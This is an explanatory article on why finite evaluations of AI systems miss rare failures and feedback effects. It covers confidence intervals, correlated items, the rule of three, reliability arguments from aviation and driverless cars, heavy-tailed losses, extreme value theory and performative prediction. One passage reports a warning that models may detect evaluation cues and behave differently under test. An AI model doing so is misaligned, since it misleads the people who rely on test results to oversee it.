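# How rare events and feedback limit evaluations of large AI systems

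## What an evaluation estimates and what its error bars leave out

An evaluation, or "eval", of an AI system is a test people run to learn how the system behaves before they rely on it. Most evaluations today test large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write text in reply to requests. Many also test agents, which are language models that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model, and customers use them when choosing between models. Governments have also begun to require evaluations. The EU's AI Act, for example, makes developers of powerful general-purpose models evaluate them, but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that the Act gives little guidance on how.

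An evaluation can test only a sample of the inputs a system will meet, so its score is an estimate. Like a poll result, it has a margin of error that statisticians can calculate. The margin is useful, but it covers less of the uncertainty than most readers of a results table would guess.

### The parts of an evaluation

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the large AI developer Anthropic, uses typical vocabulary. A *task* (or item) is one test case with a defined input and a criterion of success. Each attempt at it is a *trial*. Testers often run several trials because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. A *grader* turns each answer into a score. It may be a short program that compares the answer with a key, a human expert, or a second language model that marks the answer against written criteria.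 Model graders are cheap but have their own biases. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and the bodies they fund, advises testers in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to check model graders against human judgements on a representative sample. The reported score is usually the average over all items.

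Evaluating agents is more complicated because the grader has to inspect the state of the world as well as the text. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the grader has to check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The tester is also measuring the model together with the software around it and the wording of the task. A capable agent can fail because the task description leaves out a file path that the grader later checks.

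The right measure of success also depends on how the agent will be used. If an agent succeeds in 75% of trials, the chance that it succeeds three times in a row is about 42% (0.75 cubed). The 75% figure may be enough for a programmer who can throw away bad attempts, but the 42% figure is more useful to a company whose customers each expect the agent to work every time.

### Standard error and confidence interval

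Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 items and it passes 900. How far can anyone trust the 90%?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supplied the framework from which much later work starts. Miller treats the items as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of all the questions that the tester might have asked. The quantity of interest is the model's average score over that whole population, and the 90% is an estimate of it. The *standard error* is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true average, or in other words how much the score would jump about if the tester kept drawing fresh sets of 1,000. For items that a model either passes or fails, with pass rate p and n items, it is

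SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points.

A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which here is 90% plus or minus 1.9 points, or roughly 88.1% to 91.9%. The 95% means that if many testers each drew their own 1,000 items and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true average. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, halving the interval's width takes four times as many items.

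Two kinds of luck affect this number. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise (which questions the tester happened to draw) and prediction noise (which answers the model happened to give). Testers can average out prediction noise by asking each question several times. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question four times instead of once then halves the variance (the square of the standard error), but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

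Whether an error bar should include the uncertainty from the choice of questions depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without a clear difference in generalized accuracy.

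Comparisons between models need more data than people often expect. Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, must differ by about 11 points for a simple comparison to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. On Miller's assumptions, a tester needs about 1,000 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap.

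Many specialised tests are far smaller, and the textbook formula becomes less reliable for them. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of evaluations with known pass rates. With 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely at a perfect score, which is the result developers hope for in safety testing. If a model passes 20 items out of 20, then p(1 − p) is zero and the interval has no width. The Wilson interval, an older formula that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from about 84% to 100% in the same case.

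### Related questions count for less

The formula also assumes that items are independent, and often they aren't. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, using results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

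Survey statisticians have a compact formula for the loss, the *design effect*. If items come in groups of m, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between scores within a group, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of items by this factor gives the effective sample size. For the 900 passes out of 1,000, with the items in groups of ten:

| Correlation within a group | Design effect | Effective number of items | 95% interval around 90% |
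|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 | ± 1.9 points |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 | ± 2.6 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 182 | ± 4.4 points |
| 1 | 10.0 | 100 | ± 5.9 points |

In the last row, the ten items in each group always pass or fail together, so the 1,000 items provide no more information than 100 items, one from each group.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary when test problems share a source. GSM-Symbolic is a collection of school mathematics problems generated from templates, with many variants of each. Qiu compared a small mathematical model's scores across repeated draws of 100 problems. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so with 10 templates it contained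 the correct score only about half the time. Qiu also found an effect in less uniform groups. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories, 40 tasks from two repositories gave an estimate about as precise as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole set.

Miller's remedy is to estimate the correlation from the test results themselves, which works when there are hundreds of groups, as in DROP. With few groups, there is too little data to estimate it well. Qiu tried a similar method that resamples whole groups, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. Taking the correlation from earlier results on other questions or other systems worked much better. Those intervals contained the true value 93% to 98% of the time, at least when the score was the success rate of a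 single attempt. This approach requires no new testing when the earlier results are already public.

An evaluation's sample size depends on the claim being made. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, in a comment reprinted in *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), gave the example of a science test with 3 topics, 150 questions, 10 answers to each question and one trained model. The sample size is 1,500 if the claim is about this model on these questions, 150 if it is about other questions, 3 if it is about other topics, and 1 if it is about another model trained with the same recipe.

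### Precision and validity

All of these corrections improve *precision*, which is how closely repeated measurements agree. *Validity* is a separate property, which is whether the measurement bears on what people want to know. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that a benchmark can repeatedly give the same score while systematically missing part of its target.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That omission hides how precise the results are, but it is fairly easy to fix. The way benchmarks choose their items is more troubling. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items, while 12.3% relied entirely on conveniently available data and another 27% did so in part. Miller's super-population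 is openly hypothetical, and the interval is meaningful only to the extent that the items resemble a random draw from a population somebody cares about. If a team collects items because they were easy to find, its interval applies only to items that are easy to find. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the score is a poor guide to how well a model handles large numbers.

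The *evaluation distribution* is the mix of inputs that the test items come from, and the *deployment distribution* is the mix that the system receives in real use. Suppose the 1,000 items above consist of 900 short questions, of which the model passes 94%, and 100 long ones, of which it passes 54%. It then passes 846 plus 54, or 900 items, which is 90%. If real users send short and long questions in equal numbers, the same model will pass 74%. Enlarging the test to 100,000 items in the original mix would narrow the error bar to plus or minus 0.2 points, but the estimate would still be 90%.

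Testers often deliberately choose a mix of prompts that differs from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) observes that pre-release tests across the industry mostly use prompts chosen because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. Such prompts are useful for finding failures but bad for estimating how often they will happen. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two popular collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and concluded that the collections cover a narrow range of requests, measurably different from ordinary use. The comparison measures text similarity, so it doesn't show how much failure rates would differ. It also doesn't cover real attackers, whose requests nobody has published at scale.

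One response is to make the conditions part of the claim. Engineers who test self-driving cars already specify the roads, weather and traffic for which a result holds, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that any statement about a deployed AI system needs to specify its conditions too. But some conditions exist only in the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models may behave differently when cues in the input suggest an evaluation, and that a model may have detected the evaluation even if its output never mentions being tested.

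### What remains outside the interval

With the right formula, a confidence interval is a good measure of the uncertainty that comes from sampling the evaluation distribution. It doesn't account for failures too rare to appear in the sample, changes that follow deployment, or failures that affect many systems at once.

A forty-minute driving test will almost never include a child running out from between parked cars, so the examiner can grade every manoeuvre correctly without learning how the candidate would react. Rare or extreme outcomes like this are called *tail events*, and an ordinary test set is unlikely to contain one. Even a system that makes no errors on 1,000 independent test items could still fail once in every few hundred uses.

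Deployment can also change the conditions that the tester measured. Suppose a test drive down an empty side street takes six minutes, and a navigation app then recommends that street. If thousands of drivers follow the advice, the street is no longer empty, and the six-minute measurement no longer holds, though it was accurate when it was made. This is *feedback*, the effect of a system on the users, data or conditions on which it is later judged or trained. Its mathematical treatment is called performative prediction.

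The last thing error bars leave out is whether different systems make the same errors, because each system is scored separately. If a class learns from a textbook with a misprint, every pupil may score 95% on the exam and get the same question wrong. A pupil who checks that answer with four classmates will hear it confirmed four times. When many parties rely on the same AI models, or tune their models to the same test, their errors can coincide in the same way. Separate averages don't reveal this problem, called *crowding*. Two systems that each fail on 10% of items may both fail on only 1% of items or on the same 10%, and researchers can find out which only by comparing errors item by item.

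## Theory: how much a finite test can say about rare failures

The textbook standard error does not work when a model passes every item, as happens in most tests for very rare failures. A calculation that uses only the probability of passing every item still works in this case.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each use with an unknown probability p, and each test is an independent draw from the same mix of inputs as real use. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The conventional upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

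(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3. At 95% confidence, the numerator rises to 4.7 with one failure and 6.3 with two.

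If a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, a service with a million uses a day would have about 3,000 failures a day, and its developer would still have had a 5% chance of seeing none in the test. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 1,000 tests aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million contains 0.1 such failures on average. The chance that it contains at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%, so a test of this size will miss the failure about 90% of the time. To bring the upper limit down to one in 10 million, the tester needs 30 million conversations with no failures.

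Real tests are usually weaker than this. If items come in groups of ten that always pass or fail together, 1,000 clean items count as 100 and the limit is 3%, not 0.3%. If the grader notices only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. The limit also applies only to the evaluation distribution, so the system could fail every time on a kind of request that the test leaves out. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that the possible inputs to a general-purpose system are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance.

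### From one use to a year of use

If a system fails with probability p on each use, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For the failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, this gives very different figures for a user and for the company that runs the service:

| Period of use | Conversations | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 | 0.00001% |
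| One person, ten conversations a day for a year | 3,650 | 0.04% |
| Whole service, one day | 1 million | 10% |
| Whole service, one week | 7 million | 50% |
| Whole service, 30 days | 30 million | 95% |
| Whole service, one year | 365 million | Almost 100% (36 or 37 failures expected) |

A user can reasonably ignore this risk, but the company should plan for a failure about every ten days. The table also shows that to be 95% confident of less than one expected failure over some period, a developer needs about three times as many tests without a failure as there will be uses in that period. For a year of this service, that's 1.1 billion tests.

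### The reliability arguments of 1993

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Regulators wanted critical flight systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Such a strict limit makes sense because the risk adds up across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

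Could a manufacturer show by testing that its software is this reliable? Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a *prior* (a distribution of belief held before the test) and updates it as results arrive. For an observer with no initial view of the failure rate, the probability that software survives another t hours, after t₀ hours without failure, is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

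Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An even chance of lasting a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 114,000 years.

The same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

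Fixing bugs during testing has diminishing returns. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so later ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves the software less. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Repairs can also introduce new faults, so after each repair engineers need another long run without failures before they can be confident that they haven't made the software worse.

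Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. The reduction depends on how much faster the tests run than real use. Developers of a language model can test thousands of copies in parallel, which flight engineers couldn't do. But customers also run thousands of copies in parallel, so the amount of testing needed grows with use.

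### Adding evidence from design

One objection is that engineers judge an aircraft by more than test hours. They also know how the system works, who built it and how similar systems performed, and a Bayesian can include all of this in the prior.

Suppose the design evidence makes assessors 90% sure that a system lacks a certain flaw. If the flaw exists, it causes a failure once in 1,000 uses. After 3,000 clean tests, the probability that it exists falls from 10% to about 0.6%, so the tests add a lot to the design evidence. But if the flaw would cause a failure only once in 10 million uses, the same tests leave the probability at about 10%. Conclusions about the rarest failures therefore depend almost entirely on the prior probability, which here comes from the design evidence.

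The main question is therefore whether anyone has good grounds for a strong prior, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone does. If a development method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and the observer had no view beforehand, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is far too low for a flight computer. Mathematical proofs about software are stronger evidence, but they apply to formal descriptions of the software and its surroundings, and either description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all these sources of evidence would support somewhat stronger claims, but not claims of one failure in a billion hours.

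A better prior can come from the system's structure. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how assessors can use simple arithmetic if a complex, heavily tested channel is paired with one so simple that it may have no faults at all. Suppose the complex channel fails on one demand in 10,000, and assessors see a one-in-1,000 chance that the simple channel contains any fault. If those two judgements are independent, the chance that both channels fail on a demand is at most one in 10 million. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of how often the channels fail together, which is usually the hardest number to obtain. Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* extends the approach to systems that must respond within fixed times. A short program that blocks certain actions is a better candidate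 for the simple channel than a large language model, since nobody can inspect a large language model and conclude that it has no faults.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still held after two decades. Cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but with enough simulated hours, the main source of doubt becomes the test equipment and the method for deciding whether an output is correct. They also objected to readers who credited them with a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The reliability that assessors can establish depends on the system and the evidence, and simple systems allow stronger claims than complex ones.

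### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a good test of this theory because their failures are easy to count and the companies have now driven a great many miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would have to drive hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability. They concluded that test drives alone could not show that the cars were safe before release.

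The lowest figure again comes from the rule of three. American drivers at the time caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports this as the distance RAND said autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

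Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much more driving. If their true death rate were 20% below the human one, it would take about 5 billion miles, during which about 43 people would die. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) used this case to compare RAND's method with Bayesian ones. One of them, conservative Bayesian inference, lets assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and then assumes the worst prior that fits them. With 43 deaths, it required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods, a result that also appears in the earlier *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). Cautious assessors who combine prior evidence with tests may therefore need more miles than RAND's method requires.

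The companies have since done much of the driving, with passengers on board. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, almost exactly RAND's lowest figure. If no crash in those miles had killed anyone, the upper limit on their death rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles. Even that would show only that the cars were probably no deadlier than average American drivers in RAND's data. Waymo advises against national comparisons because crash rates vary greatly between places. Its published comparisons combine deaths with serious injuries.

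The evidence is much stronger for crashes that caused either a serious injury or a death. Over the 170.7 million miles to December 2025, Waymo's cars had about 3 such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 38 over the same distance in the same areas. If we treat the human rate as known, a 95% interval around 3 crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of between 77% and 98%. Three is a small count, but the gap is so large that chance is very unlikely to explain it. The figures to June 2026 show a 95% reduction in these crashes and an 82% reduction in crashes with any injury. Because injuries are more common than deaths, the same mileage can be enough to answer a question about injuries but not one about deaths.

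Most of this evidence comes from Waymo or its partners, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Some independent support comes from a study reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million driverless miles.

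A harder problem is that the 270 million miles combine results from many software and hardware releases, because dividing the miles between them would leave too few for each. The total is good evidence about Waymo's record, but it is weaker evidence about the next release. Waymo relies on a separate safety review to decide whether to deploy a release, and afterwards uses the crash data to check whether the review process works. As RAND predicted, this kind of evidence arrived only after release.

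### When some failures cost far more than others

So far, every failure has counted equally, however severe. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it does not specify how to measure or combine the two, according to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026). The natural choice is to multiply them to get an average loss, which can be very hard to estimate.

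A distribution has a *heavy tail* when extreme values are common enough to dominate averages and totals. Wealth is distributed this way, so one billionaire in a room of a thousand people can own more than everyone else combined. Human heights are easy to average because nobody is a hundred times taller than anyone else.

The standard mathematical example is the Pareto distribution. Suppose every failure costs at least $1,000, and the probability that it costs more than x dollars is

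P(loss > x) = (1,000/x)^α, with α = 1.2.

The exponent α sets how quickly large losses become rare. Here the true average is α/(α − 1) times the minimum, or $6,000, although half of all failures cost less than about $1,800. One failure in a thousand costs more than $316,000, and one in a million costs more than $100 million.

If a tester records 1,000 of these failures and averages their costs, the result will usually be too low. There's a 37% chance that none of them costs more than $316,000, and samples without such a loss average only about $4,100, because losses above $316,000 account for 32% of the true average. Occasionally a sample includes an enormous loss and its average is far too high. A single $100 million loss, for example, adds $100,000 to the sample average. These few large overestimates balance the many underestimates. For large samples from a Pareto distribution with α between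 1 and 2, the chance that the sample average falls below the true average approaches 1/α, which is 83% here.

More data reduces the error very slowly. With α = 1.2, halving the typical error takes 64 times as many observations, instead of the usual four times. The usual standard error is also unreliable, because the distribution's variance is infinite and the variance calculated from a sample does not converge as the sample grows. If α is 1 or lower, the average is infinite too.

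Navaie treats the potential harms of advanced AI as heavy-tailed in this way, and argues that researchers should therefore try to limit the worst outcomes instead of reporting average performance. That conclusion depends on the shape of the tail. The harm from a chatbot that occasionally gives a wrong recipe may have a natural limit, while the harm from an agent that controls a company's bank account may not. To find out which case applies, testers have to estimate the tail, where they have the fewest observations.

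### Extreme value theory

*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample and extrapolates beyond them. Dam engineers, for example, use it to estimate the size of a once-in-1,000-years flood from a century of river records.

The theory begins with a result about maxima. Take the largest of n independent draws, repeat this many times with fresh draws, and look at how the maxima vary. As n grows, and after suitable shifting and rescaling, their distribution can settle into only three types. (Averages have a similar property: under broad conditions they settle into a bell curve.)

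- The Gumbel type arises when the tail falls off roughly exponentially. The normal distribution belongs here.
- The Fréchet type arises from heavy tails, such as the Pareto.
- The Weibull type arises for many quantities with a fixed maximum.

A single number, the *shape parameter* ξ (xi), distinguishes the three distributions. It is zero for Gumbel, positive for Fréchet and negative for Weibull. For a Pareto distribution ξ is 1/α, so ξ is 0.83 for the losses above.

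Using only maxima wastes data, so statisticians often keep every value above some high threshold u. If the threshold is high enough, the chance that such a value exceeds u by more than y is approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ (sigma) sets the scale. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an ordinary exponential decline.

The *survival curve* shows, for each value x, the fraction of cases that exceed x. If ξ is zero, the logarithm of that fraction falls in a straight line above the threshold, so a tester can extrapolate by extending the line. Suppose a grader gives each of a model's answers a danger score, and one answer in 100 scores above 5 while one in 1,000 scores above 7. Each extra 2 points makes an answer ten times rarer. By extending the line another 8 points, the tester can estimate that one answer in 10 million scores above 15, despite having collected far fewer than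 10 million answers. Researchers have used nearly straight survival curves to forecast rare outputs of language models.

### Why a fitted tail is fragile

The straight line depends on ξ being zero. Other values of ξ can fit the same two observations exactly and give very different forecasts:

| Shape parameter ξ | Score that one answer in 10 million exceeds | Chance of a score above 15 |
|---|---|---|
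| −0.2 | 9.9 | None (the maximum is 10.4) |
| 0 | 15 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.2 | 35.8 | 1 in 93,000 |

If a score above 15 means serious harm, a service with a million uses a day will either never cause it, cause it once every ten days, or cause it eleven times a day.

Data can narrow the range of plausible values for ξ, but only the extreme observations help much. When ξ is near zero, the standard error of its usual estimate is about 1/√k, where k is the number of observations above the threshold. A tester who scores 10,000 answers and keeps the top 1% has 100 such observations, which gives a standard error of about 0.1 and a 95% interval of about plus or minus 0.2. An estimate of exactly zero would therefore not rule out any of the three rows of the table.

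Lowering the threshold provides more observations, but these come from the ordinary part of the distribution, where the formula may not hold. Extrapolation can go wrong even when the data are well behaved. The normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel type, yet its log-survival curve keeps bending downwards, so a straight line through the values that one case in 100 and one in 1,000 exceed would overstate the chance of a one-in-10-million value by a factor of about 17. That error is on the safe side, but with a heavy tail the line would understate the chance.

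All of this also assumes that the extreme cases have the same causes as the milder ones. A century of river levels may give a good estimate of the worst flood that rain will cause, but not of the flood that follows if a dam upstream collapses. Banks had a similar problem when they used data from calm years to estimate Value-at-Risk, the loss they should exceed only on rare days. A language model's worst answers may likewise come from a trigger that no test prompt contains. In that case, extending the survival curve of its ordinary answers gives the wrong forecast, even if the curve is straight.

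## Theory: how deployment changes what was measured

The rule of three and the formulas of extreme value theory assume that test cases and real cases come from the same fixed mix, an assumption that feedback can break. The theory of such feedback is called performative prediction, after the philosophers' term for sentences such as "I promise", which perform an action instead of describing one.

### The distribution map

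Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the theory its standard form. A model has parameters θ (theta), the numbers that training sets. The *distribution map* D(θ) is the mix of cases that arises once the model with those parameters is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on a case z. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the cases that its own deployment brings about:

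PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

Since θ appears twice, changing the model changes both its answers and the cases it receives. Ordinary machine-learning theory covers only the first effect.

Feedback can make a model look more or less accurate than it is. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two kinds of hospital model. One predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. Its feedback is *self-negating*, because staff give extra care to patients at high risk and prevent some returns, so useful predictions look wrong. The other kind predicts death, and its feedback can be *self-fulfilling*. If a high predicted risk leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient may die as a result, and the prediction will count as correct.

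### What a pre-release test measures

Before release, a developer can test a new model only on cases that arose under an older model, or under none. Let R(old, new) be the new model's average loss on the cases that the old model brings about. Perdomo and colleagues call this the *decoupled* performative risk. The test estimates R(old, new), but users will experience R(new, new). The total change from replacing one model with the other has two parts:

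R(new, new) − R(old, old) = [R(old, new) − R(old, old)] + [R(new, new) − R(old, new)].

The first bracket is the improvement on existing cases, which the developer can measure. The second is the effect of the release on the cases themselves. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the first bracket but no information about the second.

An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows how much deployment can change a model's error. Suppose a news site shows equal numbers of local and foreign stories and predicts a 50% chance of a click for each, while readers actually click on 70% of the local stories and 30% of the foreign ones. A new model predicts 70% and 30%, and its average squared error on the existing data is 0.21. The site gives more prominence to stories with high predictions, so for every 10 percentage points a prediction is above or below 50%, the click rate rises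 or falls by 2 points. After release, readers click on 74% of local stories and 26% of foreign ones, and the error falls to 0.194. If readers instead reacted against the site's choices equally strongly, the rates would be 66% and 34% and the error would rise to 0.226, but the pre-release test would still give 0.21.

The second bracket is limited if people respond smoothly. If the mix of cases moves by at most ε per unit of change in the parameters, and the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in a case, the second bracket can't exceed L × ε × the distance between the old and new parameters. A pre-release test is therefore a safer guide to a minor update than to a very different model.

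### Stable and optimal models

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the cases it brings about would produce the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the cases it brings about.

The stable and optimal models can differ. In the self-fulfilling version of the news example, the stable model predicts 75% and 25%, and readers click at exactly those rates. Its error is 0.1875. The optimal model predicts 83.3% and 16.7%, while the true rates are 76.7% and 23.3%. Its predictions are exaggerated, but its error is lower, at 0.1833, because the exaggeration makes readers' clicks easier to predict. A developer who minimised this error would end up with a model that influenced readers more and whose predictions were further from the true click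 rates.

Stability is also easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a developer can test a single deployed model for stability by retraining it on the data its deployment produces. To confirm that the model is optimal, the developer would need to know how people would respond to every other model.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

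ε < γ/β.

Here ε is again the sensitivity of the cases to the model. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds remove at least 99.9% of the distance. The theorem requires the loss to be smooth and strongly curved, and the developer to have unlimited data in each round. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that in the basic theory, the environment has no memory, so people respond to each model as if it were the first.

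Retraining can fail when people respond abruptly to a forecast. Suppose everyone avoids a bar if the forecast chance of a crowd is 50% or more, and everyone goes if it is lower. A forecast of 100% empties the bar, so retraining produces a forecast of 0%, which fills it again. The forecasts alternate forever, and no stable forecast exists.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) argue in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that such jumps are common. If doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, a tiny change in the prediction can decide whether a patient gets treatment. They therefore consider the assumption that a model's influence is weak and smooth plainly false in many applications. They propose choosing at random among several models instead. For any convex (bowl-shaped) loss, some mixture of models is stable on average, meaning that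 no single model would have had a lower loss on the cases the mixture produced. A developer needs roughly d × log(1/τ) deployments to find such a mixture, where d is the number of parameters and τ is the tolerated error. A company that releases a few dozen models a year might manage this for a model with a handful of parameters, but not for a language model with billions.

### Retraining towards a stable signal

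Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, offers a more hopeful account of strong feedback. Suppose a video site predicts how long visitors will watch each video, and promotes the videos with high predictions. The average watch time is αf* + βf, where f* is the video's own appeal, f is the current prediction, α is the strength of the appeal and β is the strength of the feedback. Retraining with squared error gives

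f(t+1) = (αf* + βf(t))/(1 + δ).

The number δ is a penalty on large predictions, known as *regularisation*. Developers normally use it to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it limits the feedback. The table shows what happens to a video whose own appeal is worth 10 minutes, with α = 1 and a first prediction of zero.

| Retraining round | β = 0.5, δ = 0 | β = 1.5, δ = 0 | β = 1.5, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
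| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 25 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 47.5 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 81.3 | 13.7 |
| Final prediction | 20 | None (grows without limit) | 20 |
| Final watch time | 20 | None | 40 |

With β = 0.5, the prediction settles at 2f*, or 20 minutes. Visitors then watch for 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 minutes, so a check of accuracy after release would show no error, even though the prediction itself causes half of that time.

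The predictions converge only if β is smaller than 1 + δ in absolute value, so with β = 1.5 they diverge unless δ exceeds 0.5. A penalty of δ = 1 makes them converge, but to half the true watch time, because the final outcome is always 1 + δ times the final prediction.

Hardt is optimistic about the order of the videos. The final prediction is αf*/(1 + δ − β), a fixed multiple of f*, so a video with half the appeal of another gets half the prediction, and the ranking is correct even though the absolute numbers are distorted. Hardt concludes that if clicks depend 90% on a platform's own ranking and 10% on quality, suitably controlled retraining will still eventually order items by quality. The site can also calculate its own influence from three successive models. In the first column, the prediction rises by 5 minutes and then by 2.5, so β is 0.5 and only 10 of the final 20 minutes are due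 to the video.

The ranking result depends on feedback being equally strong for every item. Hardt's formulas also allow β to vary between items, which can change the order. Suppose one video is worth 10 minutes with β = 0.2, and another is worth 8 minutes with β = 0.5. Without a penalty they settle at 12.5 and 16 minutes, so the worse video ranks first. Promotion probably helps some videos more than others, for instance those with a striking title. Calculating β from three models also fails if the feedback or the videos' appeal changes between rounds.

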